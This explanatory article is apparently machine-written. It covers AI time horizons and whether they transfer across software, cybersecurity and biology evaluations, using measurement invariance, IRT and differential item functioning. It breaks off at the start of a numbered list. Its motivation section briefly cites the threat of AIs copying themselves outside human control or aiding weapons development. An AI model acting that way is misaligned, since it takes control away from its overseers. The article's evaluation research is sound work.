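# Testing whether AI time horizons transfer across biology, cybersecurity and software

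## How a time horizon is measured and why evaluators want to use it across domains

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person four hours. "Agent" here means an AI model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it on a task. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software tasks. Researchers have since applied it to cybersecurity ("cyber" for short), and some readers apply it to biology too. Four hours may not mean the same thing in all three domains. This matters because people use the chart of software time horizons to judge how close AI is to dangerous hacking or to helping with a biological weapon.

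### From timed people to a fitted curve

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. They defined a task's human time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Failed attempts were left out of this calculation. The professionals made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. Excluding the tasks that take seconds, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

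Next the team ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. (Some tasks have a graded score; there the pass mark was a level of human performance.) Then they fitted a curve to each agent's results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it is

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2(t)$$

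where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the human time, here in minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is 0 when success and failure are equally likely and about 1.386 when the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The number $\alpha$ is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task. The slope, $\beta$, is how far the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. To find the 50% horizon, set the right-hand side to 0 and solve for $t$, which gives $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For the 80% horizon, set it to 1.386.

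OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for it: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two times are $\log_2(137/25) \approx 2.454$ doublings apart, and over that stretch the log-odds fall by 1.386. So $\beta \approx 1.386/2.454 \approx 0.565$, and $\alpha \approx 0.565 \times \log_2(137) \approx 4.01$. Each doubling of human time multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, and the whole curve follows:

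| Human time of the task | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve crosses 99% success at a task length of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

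A predicted 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so success on individual tasks can be much more or less likely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. This differs from how long an agent can work alone, because agents that succeed are usually much faster than people.

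The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate can change which agent ranks first. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. The ranking can reverse because each agent's curve has its own slope. Some reversals may be noise, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all agents predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, and curves with the same slope never cross.

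### Human time in place of difficulty

The equation is a close relative of one from psychometrics, the field that builds and checks tests of human abilities. Picture an examiner who knows neither how strong the pupils are nor how hard the questions are, and who has only a grid of right and wrong answers. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for that situation. It gives each pupil a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty, on one scale, and picks the numbers that best explain the grid. In a simple version,

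$$\text{log-odds of a right answer} = \beta \times (\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$$

A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance. Nobody observes either quantity directly.

The same model applies to AI agents, with agents replacing pupils and tasks replacing questions. If an agent's ability is $\log_2$ of its 50% horizon and a task's difficulty is $\log_2$ of the human time, the result is METR's equation, with $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ times the ability. Kwa and colleagues note that they depart from ordinary IRT by taking difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the agents' successes and failures.

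Timing skilled people on the tasks gives the ability scale a unit. Readers who couldn't interpret an ability of 1.3 on an item response theory (IRT) scale can understand two hours of skilled work. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an external scale the plot's key idea, and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an IRT-based measure that pools many benchmarks but has no such unit.

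Hours also appear to make results comparable across domains. An evaluator who uses ordinary IRT has to link a biology test to a software test, for instance by running the same agents on both and assuming that one ability explains both sets of results. Human time seems to make this step unnecessary, because the evaluator can time biologists on the biology tasks, fit the curve, and get a time horizon in hours, just as for software.

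A time horizon measured in one domain applies to another without separate testing only if a four-hour task in one is as hard for an agent as a four-hour task in the other. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues report that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, and Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty does not rise evenly with each doubling of human time.

### The tasks and the people behind the number

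Most published horizons from 2026 rest on a suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) made it from the previous suite of 170 tasks by dropping 15, revising 53 and adding 73 new ones. Kwa and colleagues give examples of short and long tasks from the original suite. In one three-second task, the agent has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a task of just under an hour, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of closely related tasks. Agents tend to pass or fail related tasks together, so METR gives each task less weight the larger its family is.

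About four people typically attempted each task. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's value. These gaps are concentrated among the long tasks, where the best agents' horizons now fall. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. There are also few long tasks, so the error bars are wide. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the new suite, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to roughly 3 to 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wider interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

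A time horizon also depends on whose times are used. The people METR times get roughly the same instructions as an agent and have no history with the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own pending code fixes to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Using the maintainers' times would have given the same agents a far shorter horizon on the same tasks. A comparable figure for biology would therefore require timing biologists who are about as familiar with their tasks as those contractors were with theirs, and it is not clear who those biologists would be.

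METR describes the tasks in its suite as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the usual label "software" is too narrow. Because the suite includes cybersecurity, comparing a cyber horizon with METR's horizon partly compares cyber with itself. METR's list doesn't include biology, and although one nine-minute example involves a molecular dynamics simulation, the work is to find and fix a bug in its input files.

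### Where software horizons stand in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updated METR's time horizon estimates using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The horizons of frontier models now double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same update as showing that models can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If a working week is their 50% horizon, the models still fail about half of their attempts at tasks of that length. Faisal adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, which makes the exact horizon less certain than the direction of change.

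Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers might use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the evaluation-design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models likely do worse on such work because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

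Time horizons may drop similarly on ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes on the companies' own tasks. Estimates in line with the METR trend were 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from a different capability index. Still, a gap that size would mean that horizons fail to transfer even between a test suite and the daily work of the companies that build the models.

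### What people infer from the software trend

Concern about dangerous uses partly motivated the measurement of time horizons from the start. Kwa and colleagues open with the possibility that capable AIs could develop chemical or biological weapons, or copy themselves outside human control, and they note that many developers have committed to tying safeguards to measured capabilities. But timing skilled people is slow and expensive, and it has gone furthest in software, so evaluators may be tempted to use the software time horizon as an estimate for other domains.

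The chart also has a large audience. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for posting it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, and mention that it has been compared to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that alerted people to climate change.

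Evaluators can read a steep rise in time horizons on software tasks as a warning that agents will soon manage long operations in cyber attacks or biological misuse. They can also find the software results reassuring, because if agents can manage a day's work and a weapons project takes trained people many months, the danger looks some way off. Both inferences fail if hours are not comparable across domains. A false warning costs money and delays useful products, while false reassurance leaves a dangerous capability without safeguards.

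These readings rely on three separate inferences: that agents have the same horizon in the other domain, that their horizons grow at the same rate there, and that the agents rank in the same order.

The boldest inference is that a model's time horizon is about as long in one domain as in another. METR rejects this and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

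The claim that horizons grow at the same rate across domains is weaker than the claim that they are equal, but more useful. Suppose the cyber horizon were a quarter of the software horizon and both doubled every 3.6 months. Cyber would then trail software by two doublings, so the software trend could be used to forecast cyber about seven months ahead. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave this idea some support, finding similar exponential trends at different levels. Growth rates also change little when analysts treat the human times differently. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks may affect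 growth rates more, and moving from software to biology changes the tasks far more than METR did when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1. With that update, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The sets of models differed somewhat, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Developers' choices about what to train on could make a ranking by software horizon misleading in other domains. An evaluator who trusts the ranking might run expensive biology tests only on the agent with the longest software horizon, and assume that the agents below it are less dangerous. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and argued that a developer could raise its measured horizon by training on machine-learning and cyber problems. It also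 speculated that Anthropic's reluctance to train on cyber might explain low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours. If developers do hold back training in one dangerous domain but not in another, two agents with equal software horizons could have very different abilities in the domains that evaluators most need to measure.

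## What it means for one horizon to hold in several domains

Requiring equal human time to mean equal difficulty in every domain is a special case of what psychometricians call measurement invariance. They studied it long before AI agents existed because they often compare groups of people who may respond to a test differently.

### Measurement invariance and its levels

The standard definition appears in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, which credits it to Mellenbergh (1989). Let $x$ be the scores on a test, $w$ the unobserved quantity that the test measures, and $v$ a characteristic such as sex or nationality. The test is invariant with respect to that characteristic if

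$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the scores. In words, an examiner who already knows a person's ability cannot predict the score any better by also learning the person's group. The groups may still differ in ability. The definition only rules out different scores for people whose ability is the same.

Meredith's data came from 86 women and 71 men, all around 53 years old, who took 12 cognitive tests. A model with three underlying abilities fitted the results well only when it also let men and women differ on individual tests. For example, Meredith attributed the difference on a test of general information to the men's better education. A man and a woman with the same three abilities would then have different expected scores on that test, so the test is not invariant between the sexes.

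Invariance comes in degrees. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the score on question $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the intercept (the expected score when the trait is zero), $\lambda_i$ is the loading (how much the score rises with each unit of the trait) and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Researchers usually check for four levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

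- *Configural*: the same questions reflect the same traits in every group, though the numbers may differ.
- *Metric*: the loadings are also equal, so one more unit of the trait adds the same amount to the score in every group.
- *Scalar*: the intercepts are also equal, so the groups' average scores are comparable.
- *Strict*: the noise also has the same variance in every group.

Loadings and intercepts matter separately, as the unit and zero of a temperature scale do. Celsius and kelvin share a unit, so a rise of 10 degrees is the same in both, but their zeros differ, so 20°C and 20 K are very different temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit don't share a unit. Metric invariance corresponds to a shared unit, and scalar invariance adds a shared zero.

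Meredith argues that fair hiring and admissions require equal noise. If scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of clearing the same cut-off. Wu, Li and Zumbo also treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing what a test measures across countries.

### The same agents, different tasks

Psychometricians usually give the same questions to different groups. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993), for instance, tests whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China are comparable. Evaluators who compare time horizons instead give different tasks to the same agents. A software suite and a biology suite may have no tasks in common, so evaluators can't check whether a given task is equally hard in both.

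Only the agents and the unit of human time carry over. The comparison therefore depends on whether an agent brings the same ability to both domains, and on whether human time converts into difficulty in the same way in both. Meredith's condition becomes

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{ability}, \text{human time}, \text{domain}) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{ability}, \text{human time})$$

If one time horizon holds in several domains, an evaluator who knows an agent's ability and how long a task takes a person can't better predict whether the agent will succeed by also knowing that the task is in biology.

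There are reasons to doubt that one horizon holds across domains. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a forum post, points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks in what sense Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. A task can take a long time because every step needs insight or because it repeats an easy step many times, and fields differ in how much of each they contain.

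The horizons also have to come from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same scaffold. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, notes that a scaffold's search strategy, tools and error recovery contribute a good deal to performance. If one team tests a model on cyber tasks with a specialist hacking scaffold and another tests it on biology tasks with a plain one, they have tested two different agents, and the gap between the horizons partly reflects the scaffolds.

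Sühr and colleagues apply invariance to another comparison, between people and AI models. They argue that a test calibrated on people may not measure the same trait in a model, so a model's score on a human personality test need not describe its personality. Time horizons avoid part of this objection because they require only that human time predicts difficulty for agents, not that people and agents find tasks hard for the same reasons. But if the reasons differ, a relationship that holds in software could easily fail in biology.

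### A model with two numbers for each domain

The following model is this reference's own translation of the invariance levels into the terms of time horizons. For an agent with ability $\theta$ and a task in domain $d$ with a human time of $t$ minutes,

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \theta - \text{difficulty}$$

$$\text{difficulty} = a_d + b_d \log_2(t) + \text{task noise}$$

The number $a_d$ is the difficulty of an average one-minute task in the domain, and $b_d$ is the difficulty that each doubling of human time adds. Task noise is how much harder or easier a task is than the average task of its length. It averages zero, and its spread may differ between domains. Ability and difficulty are both measured in log-odds, so one more unit of ability raises an agent's log-odds of success by one on every task.

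The closest published model is Nguyen and Fithian's, which they fitted to METR's suite. They also make difficulty depend on human time plus noise, and they split the noise into a part shared by a whole task family and a part specific to each task. They fit a flexible curve that is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the straight line in the model above is a simplification. Because they treat the suite as one domain, they use a single conversion function to turn human time into expected difficulty. The model above lets each domain have its own, indexed by the subscript $d$.

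At the 50% horizon, the agent's ability equals the average difficulty. Write $h_d$ for the horizon in domain $d$. Then $\theta = a_d + b_d \log_2(h_d)$, which gives

$$\log_2(h_d) = \frac{\theta - a_d}{b_d}$$

The invariance levels now have rough counterparts, and each one permits a different inference from software to another domain:

| What the domains share | Nearest classical level | What an evaluator can infer from software |
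|---|---|---|
| One ability | Configural | The ranking of agents |
| One ability and equal $b$ | Metric | The doubling time |
| One ability and equal $a$ and $b$ | Scalar | The 50% horizon |
| One ability, equal $a$ and $b$, and equal noise | Strict | The 80% horizon, and the horizon at any other success rate |

Comparing horizons across domains requires a shared ability $\theta$. If each domain had its own $\theta$, we could not infer an agent's biology results with certainty from its software results. When the ability is shared, agents must rank in the same order in every domain, for any $a$ and any positive $b$, because a higher $\theta$ always gives a longer horizon.

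If ability rises by $g$ a month, $\log_2$ of the horizon in domain $d$ rises by $g/b_d$ a month, so the horizon doubles every $b_d/g$ months. Two domains with equal $b$ therefore have the same doubling time, even if their values of $a$ differ. Their horizons also stay in a fixed ratio, because the difference in $a$ shifts every agent's horizon by the same number of doublings.

Horizons are equal at every level of ability only if both $a$ and $b$ match. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) in effect assume this in *BRIDGE*. They fitted one IRT model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking contest problems. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times the human time. They then used that line to predict human times on the other benchmarks from the agents' results alone.

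On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions fell within a factor of two of the recorded times. This is some evidence that $a$ and $b$ are close in software and in hacking contests, since a large difference in $a$ would have put most predictions outside that range. But Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks that at least one model solved. This excludes the tasks that may have been hardest for agents relative to the time humans needed, which makes the agreement look better than it would on the full benchmark.

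### What noise does to the 80% horizon

With no task noise, the 80% horizon is where ability exceeds difficulty by 1.386, the log-odds of an 80% chance. The ratio of the two horizons is then

$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = 2^{-1.386/b_d}$$

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same ratio in different notation. The ratio depends on $b$ but not on $a$. When $b$ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025, first version) reported roughly the same ratio for METR's suite.

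Noise lowers the 80% horizon further. Some tasks of a given length are unusually hard and some unusually easy, and when an agent is likely to succeed, the hard ones lower its average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 256 minutes. Without noise, the 80% horizon is 52 minutes. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units of log-odds, the 80% horizon drops to about 20 minutes. The 50% horizon stays at 256 minutes because the effects of hard and easy tasks cancel out at that length. So two domains have the same ratio between their 80% and 50% horizons if they have equal $b$ and equal noise.

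The size of this effect in METR's data is unclear. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model with task noise and calculated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, compared with METR's published figure of about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar model that gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guessed that the results differed because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates, and that errors in those estimates had made the tasks look more varied than they are.

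Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can distort comparisons between domains. Suppose evaluators time people on every software task but rely on experts' guesses for biology. Errors in the guesses would add noise to the biology results and shorten the measured 80% horizon, even if agents found the two kinds of task equally hard. Such errors also affect METR's suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for them might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is possible.

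Noise also makes $b$ harder to measure. An agent's success rate can fall slowly with task length either because each doubling adds little difficulty or because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. One curve fitted to one run per task cannot separate these explanations. Repeated runs can help, because an agent will tend to fail a task that is unusually hard for its length every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success and the runs were otherwise independent.

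### Equal horizons without invariance

An invented example shows how far a matching horizon can mislead. Take one agent with an ability of 4.8 in all three domains, and ignore noise. (With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.6$, its software horizon comes out at a little over four hours, close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.)

| Domain | $a$ | $b$ | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon if ability rises by 0.6 |
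|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0.6 | 256 min | 52 min | 512 min |
| Cyber | 0.6 | 0.6 | 128 min | 26 min | 256 min |
| Biology | 2.4 | 0.3 | 256 min | 10 min | 1,024 min |

In software, for instance, the 50% horizon is $2^{4.8/0.6} = 2^8 = 256$ minutes. In biology it is $2^{(4.8-2.4)/0.3} = 2^8$ as well.

An agent can have the same 50% horizon in software and biology but different success rates on shorter and longer tasks, so an evaluator who measured only the 50% horizons might wrongly conclude that the software chart covers biology too. In this example, short biology tasks are harder than short software tasks, but difficulty rises only half as fast with length, and the two difficulty lines happen to cross at 256 minutes, the agent's 50% horizon on this date. The agent is therefore much less reliable on short biology tasks, and its 80% horizon is 10 minutes in biology compared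 with 52 in software. On a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, however, it succeeds 28% of the time in biology and 13% in software. If the concern is a long weapons project, relying on the software results would understate the agent's chance of success by about half.

The horizons also separate as soon as ability changes. Each 0.6 rise in ability doubles the software and cyber horizons and quadruples the biology horizon. If ability keeps rising at a rate that doubles the software horizon every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate, then after a year the software horizon would be about 43 hours and the biology horizon about 433 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. So equal horizons on one date don't show invariance. The evaluator would need to test at least a second agent of different ability. An agent with an ability of 3.6, for example, would have a software horizon of 64 minutes and a biology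 horizon of 16 minutes.

Cyber is the domain where the software chart would be useful, even though the cyber horizon is half the software horizon. The ratio is the same for every agent, at both 50% and 80% success, so an evaluator could halve the software figure to get the cyber figure.

Some real domains look like cyber in this example. METR compared domains and found that horizons on visual computer use (operating a computer through its screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning benchmarks but were growing at similar rates. In the model's terms, $b$ is about the same and $a$ is higher for computer use. If $b$ is 0.6, the difference in $a$ is between 3.2 and 4.0. An agent with a 96% to 98% chance of success on a software task would then have a 50% chance on a computer-use task that takes a person the same time.

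Self-driving fits less well. METR estimated that the self-driving horizon was doubling only about 0.6 times a year, while software horizons were doubling about three times a year. With one shared ability, $b$ would have to be five times as large for driving as for software. It seems more natural to suppose that driving systems have a separate ability that improves more slowly. If so, no choice of $a$ and $b$ makes the software trend apply to them.

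METR doubted that a time horizon was the right measure for video understanding. According to Nguyen and Fithian, human time was only weakly related to AI success there, which corresponds to a $b$ near zero. The horizon formula divides by $b$, so small changes in ability then produce implausibly large changes in the horizon. If $b$ were 0.05, raising ability by 0.6 would multiply the horizon by 4,096.

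### Weaker agents or harder tasks

In the example, the agent had the same ability in every domain, and cyber tasks were harder than software tasks of the same length. The cyber horizon would also be 128 minutes if cyber tasks were exactly as hard as software tasks of the same length ($a = 0$) but the agent were weaker at cyber, with an ability of 4.2 instead of 4.8. On a one-hour task, the log-odds of success are $4.8 - 0.6 - 3.54 = 0.66$ under the first explanation and $4.2 - 0 - 3.54 = 0.66$ under the second, so both give a 66% chance of success. The two explanations give the same predictions for every task length and every agent, as long as all agents are weaker at cyber by the same 0.6.

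Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknown quantities fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The results show only the difference between ability and $a$, so they fit agents being weaker at cybersecurity, an hour of cybersecurity work being harder for agents than an hour of software work, or any mixture of the two. Running the same agents on both suites doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because attributing the whole gap to the tasks requires assuming that the agents' ability is the same in both domains.

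The horizon is 128 minutes whether the gap comes from how agents were trained or from the tasks, so an evaluator who only wants to know what today's agents can do on this set of cyber tasks can ignore the problem. The cause does matter for forecasts. If agents are weaker at cyber because developers have held back on training them for it, the gap could close quickly once a developer stops holding back, whereas a gap that comes from the tasks should last.

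This ambiguity only affects a gap that all agents share. Suppose two agents both have software horizons of 256 minutes, but one has a cyber horizon of 128 minutes and the other has one of 32 minutes. No value of $a$ for cyber can explain this difference, since $a$ is the same for both agents. Unless the difference is due to chance, the agents differ in cyber ability, and the model with one shared ability is wrong.

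Nguyen and Fithian note that difficulty in their model has no natural zero or unit, so an analyst can shift and stretch the scale without changing any prediction. If analysts fit software and biology separately, they get two scales with no formula for converting between them. The model above fixes the unit by assuming that one unit of ability adds the same log-odds in every domain. Liu and colleagues found signs that this assumption may be false. Their tasks from METR and from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software fixes, separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than their machine-learning and office tasks did.

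### Impact and differential item functioning

Psychometricians face the same ambiguity when two groups score differently on a test, and they distinguish two causes. *Impact* is a difference between the groups in the ability that the test measures. *Differential item functioning* (DIF) is a difference on a particular question between people of equal ability from different groups. DIF is uniform if the question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the amount changes with ability. A group's lower score on a question is therefore not enough to show DIF, since the group may have less of the ability.

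When evaluators apply DIF to AI, the groups are usually families of models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a question that is easier for models trained on a particular formatting convention than for equally able models that were not.

When comparing domains, impact corresponds to a real difference in the agents' ability between software and cyber. DIF corresponds to a difference in $a$ or $b$, which makes a cyber task harder or easier than a software task of the same length for an agent equally able in both. A difference in $a$ alone resembles uniform DIF, because the gap in log-odds is the same on every task. A difference in $b$ makes the gap grow or shrink with task length, which resembles non-uniform DIF, though not exactly, since non-uniform DIF changes with ability.

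*Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used* (Halpin and Gilbert, 2024) distinguishes impact, the part of an effect that would also appear on other tests of the same ability, from differential item functioning (DIF), which depends on the questions in the test. In trials of teaching programs, two reviews found that programs appeared more effective, by 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.27 in science, when the researchers had written the test themselves. One possible reason is that such tests contain material that only the pupils in the program have seen. When Halpin and Gilbert reanalyzed 22 trials and allowed for DIF, the effects depended much less on who had written the test.

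AI developers can produce the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on hacking contests, and its measured cyber horizon doubles. If the model also improves at other cyber work, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar commercial software, the gain is impact, and the model has become more dangerous. A gain limited to contest-like tasks is DIF, and the longer horizon overstates the danger.

Separating impact from DIF requires an outside assumption even in ordinary testing. Suppose that for younger pupils, question B is one unit harder than question A, and question C is one unit harder than B. For older pupils, B is still one unit harder than A, but C is two units harder than B. C may be unusually hard for the older pupils, or A and B may be unusually easy for them, in which case they are less able than they seem. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair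 Functioning*, conclude that differences in difficulty between questions can be identified from the answers, but the difficulty of a single question cannot. They therefore define DIF for pairs of questions. Meredith had proved a related result for factor analysis, where some kinds of bias are indistinguishable from natural differences between groups.

*Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers have to put both groups' results on the same scale before they can look for differential item functioning (DIF), and that they typically do this with a set of anchor items. They assume that these items are equally hard for both groups at equal ability. A difference on the anchors then counts as impact, and any further difference on another item counts as DIF.

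For agents, the anchors would be tasks for which the same human time means the same difficulty in both domains. One candidate is a one-hour scripting job that comes up in a cyber exercise but needs no knowledge of security. If agents do as well on such jobs as on one-hour software tasks, their ability has carried over, and they do worse on the other cyber tasks because human time converts to difficulty differently there. If they also do worse on the scripting jobs, the evaluator would conclude that agents are weaker in a cyber setting.

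That conclusion is only as reliable as the anchors. The scripting jobs might be harder than they look, for instance because they use unfamiliar tools, and the evaluator would then mistake difficult tasks for weak agents. Halpin and Gilbert cite Lewis (1993), who showed that the choice of anchors can even reverse the direction of impact, so the group that looks weaker with one set of anchors looks stronger with another.

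## How well human time predicts difficulty for AI agents

Evaluators who compare hours across domains assume that human time is a sound measure of difficulty. In METR's equation, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed the results of 26 agents on METR's 228 tasks and found that the increases are uneven.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

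They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in one place and flat in another. Their simpler model is

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $f$ is the conversion function, $\alpha_j$ belongs to agent $j$, and $\beta$ is the same for every agent. The curve can flatten but can't fall, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. All 26 agents share one curve. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each agent and found no improvement over straight lines, probably because a single agent's results say too little about the shape. Nguyen and Fithian's second model adds task noise.

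The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. So a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for agents than a typical 2-minute task. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

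A more flexible curve nearly always fits its own data better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four, predicted results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Keeping families whole prevents a model from scoring well just because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, and both models predicted better than the straight line in all 12 combinations.

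Most of the improvement came from agents from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, although in March 2026 METR had judged that letting AI difficulty differ from human time was relatively unlikely to move horizons that far. For the strongest agents, the curved and straight models give nearly the same results.

It is unclear why the curve flattens. METR assembled the suite from three collections of tasks, so perhaps the kind of task changes at around those lengths. If so, the curve for another software suite could flatten at different lengths. Either way, if the relationship between human time and difficulty varies within one suite, we can't assume that it is the same in biology, where the tasks differ far more.

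A bend can also make growth rates misleading. Suppose cyber tasks were harder than software tasks by a fixed amount at every length, and both conversion functions were flat between 2 and 30 minutes. While agents' software horizons grew from two hours to four, their cyber horizons might cross the flat stretch and grow tenfold. Cyber would seem to be catching up, even though the gap in difficulty had not changed.

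METR's chart is a good record of agents' ability on its own task suite. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their second model, stretched and shifted to fit the chart's scale, the points almost exactly matched METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So the bend has little effect on the ranking of agents or the picture of steady improvement. It mainly affects the values in hours, which comparisons between domains depend on.

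The suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line, and a straight-line fit would not reveal another bend. Moss found a similar problem with the trend over time. Four growth curves fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for anyone who wants to express AI ability in an outside unit such as hours:

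1. Do the tasks represent the real work that we care about?
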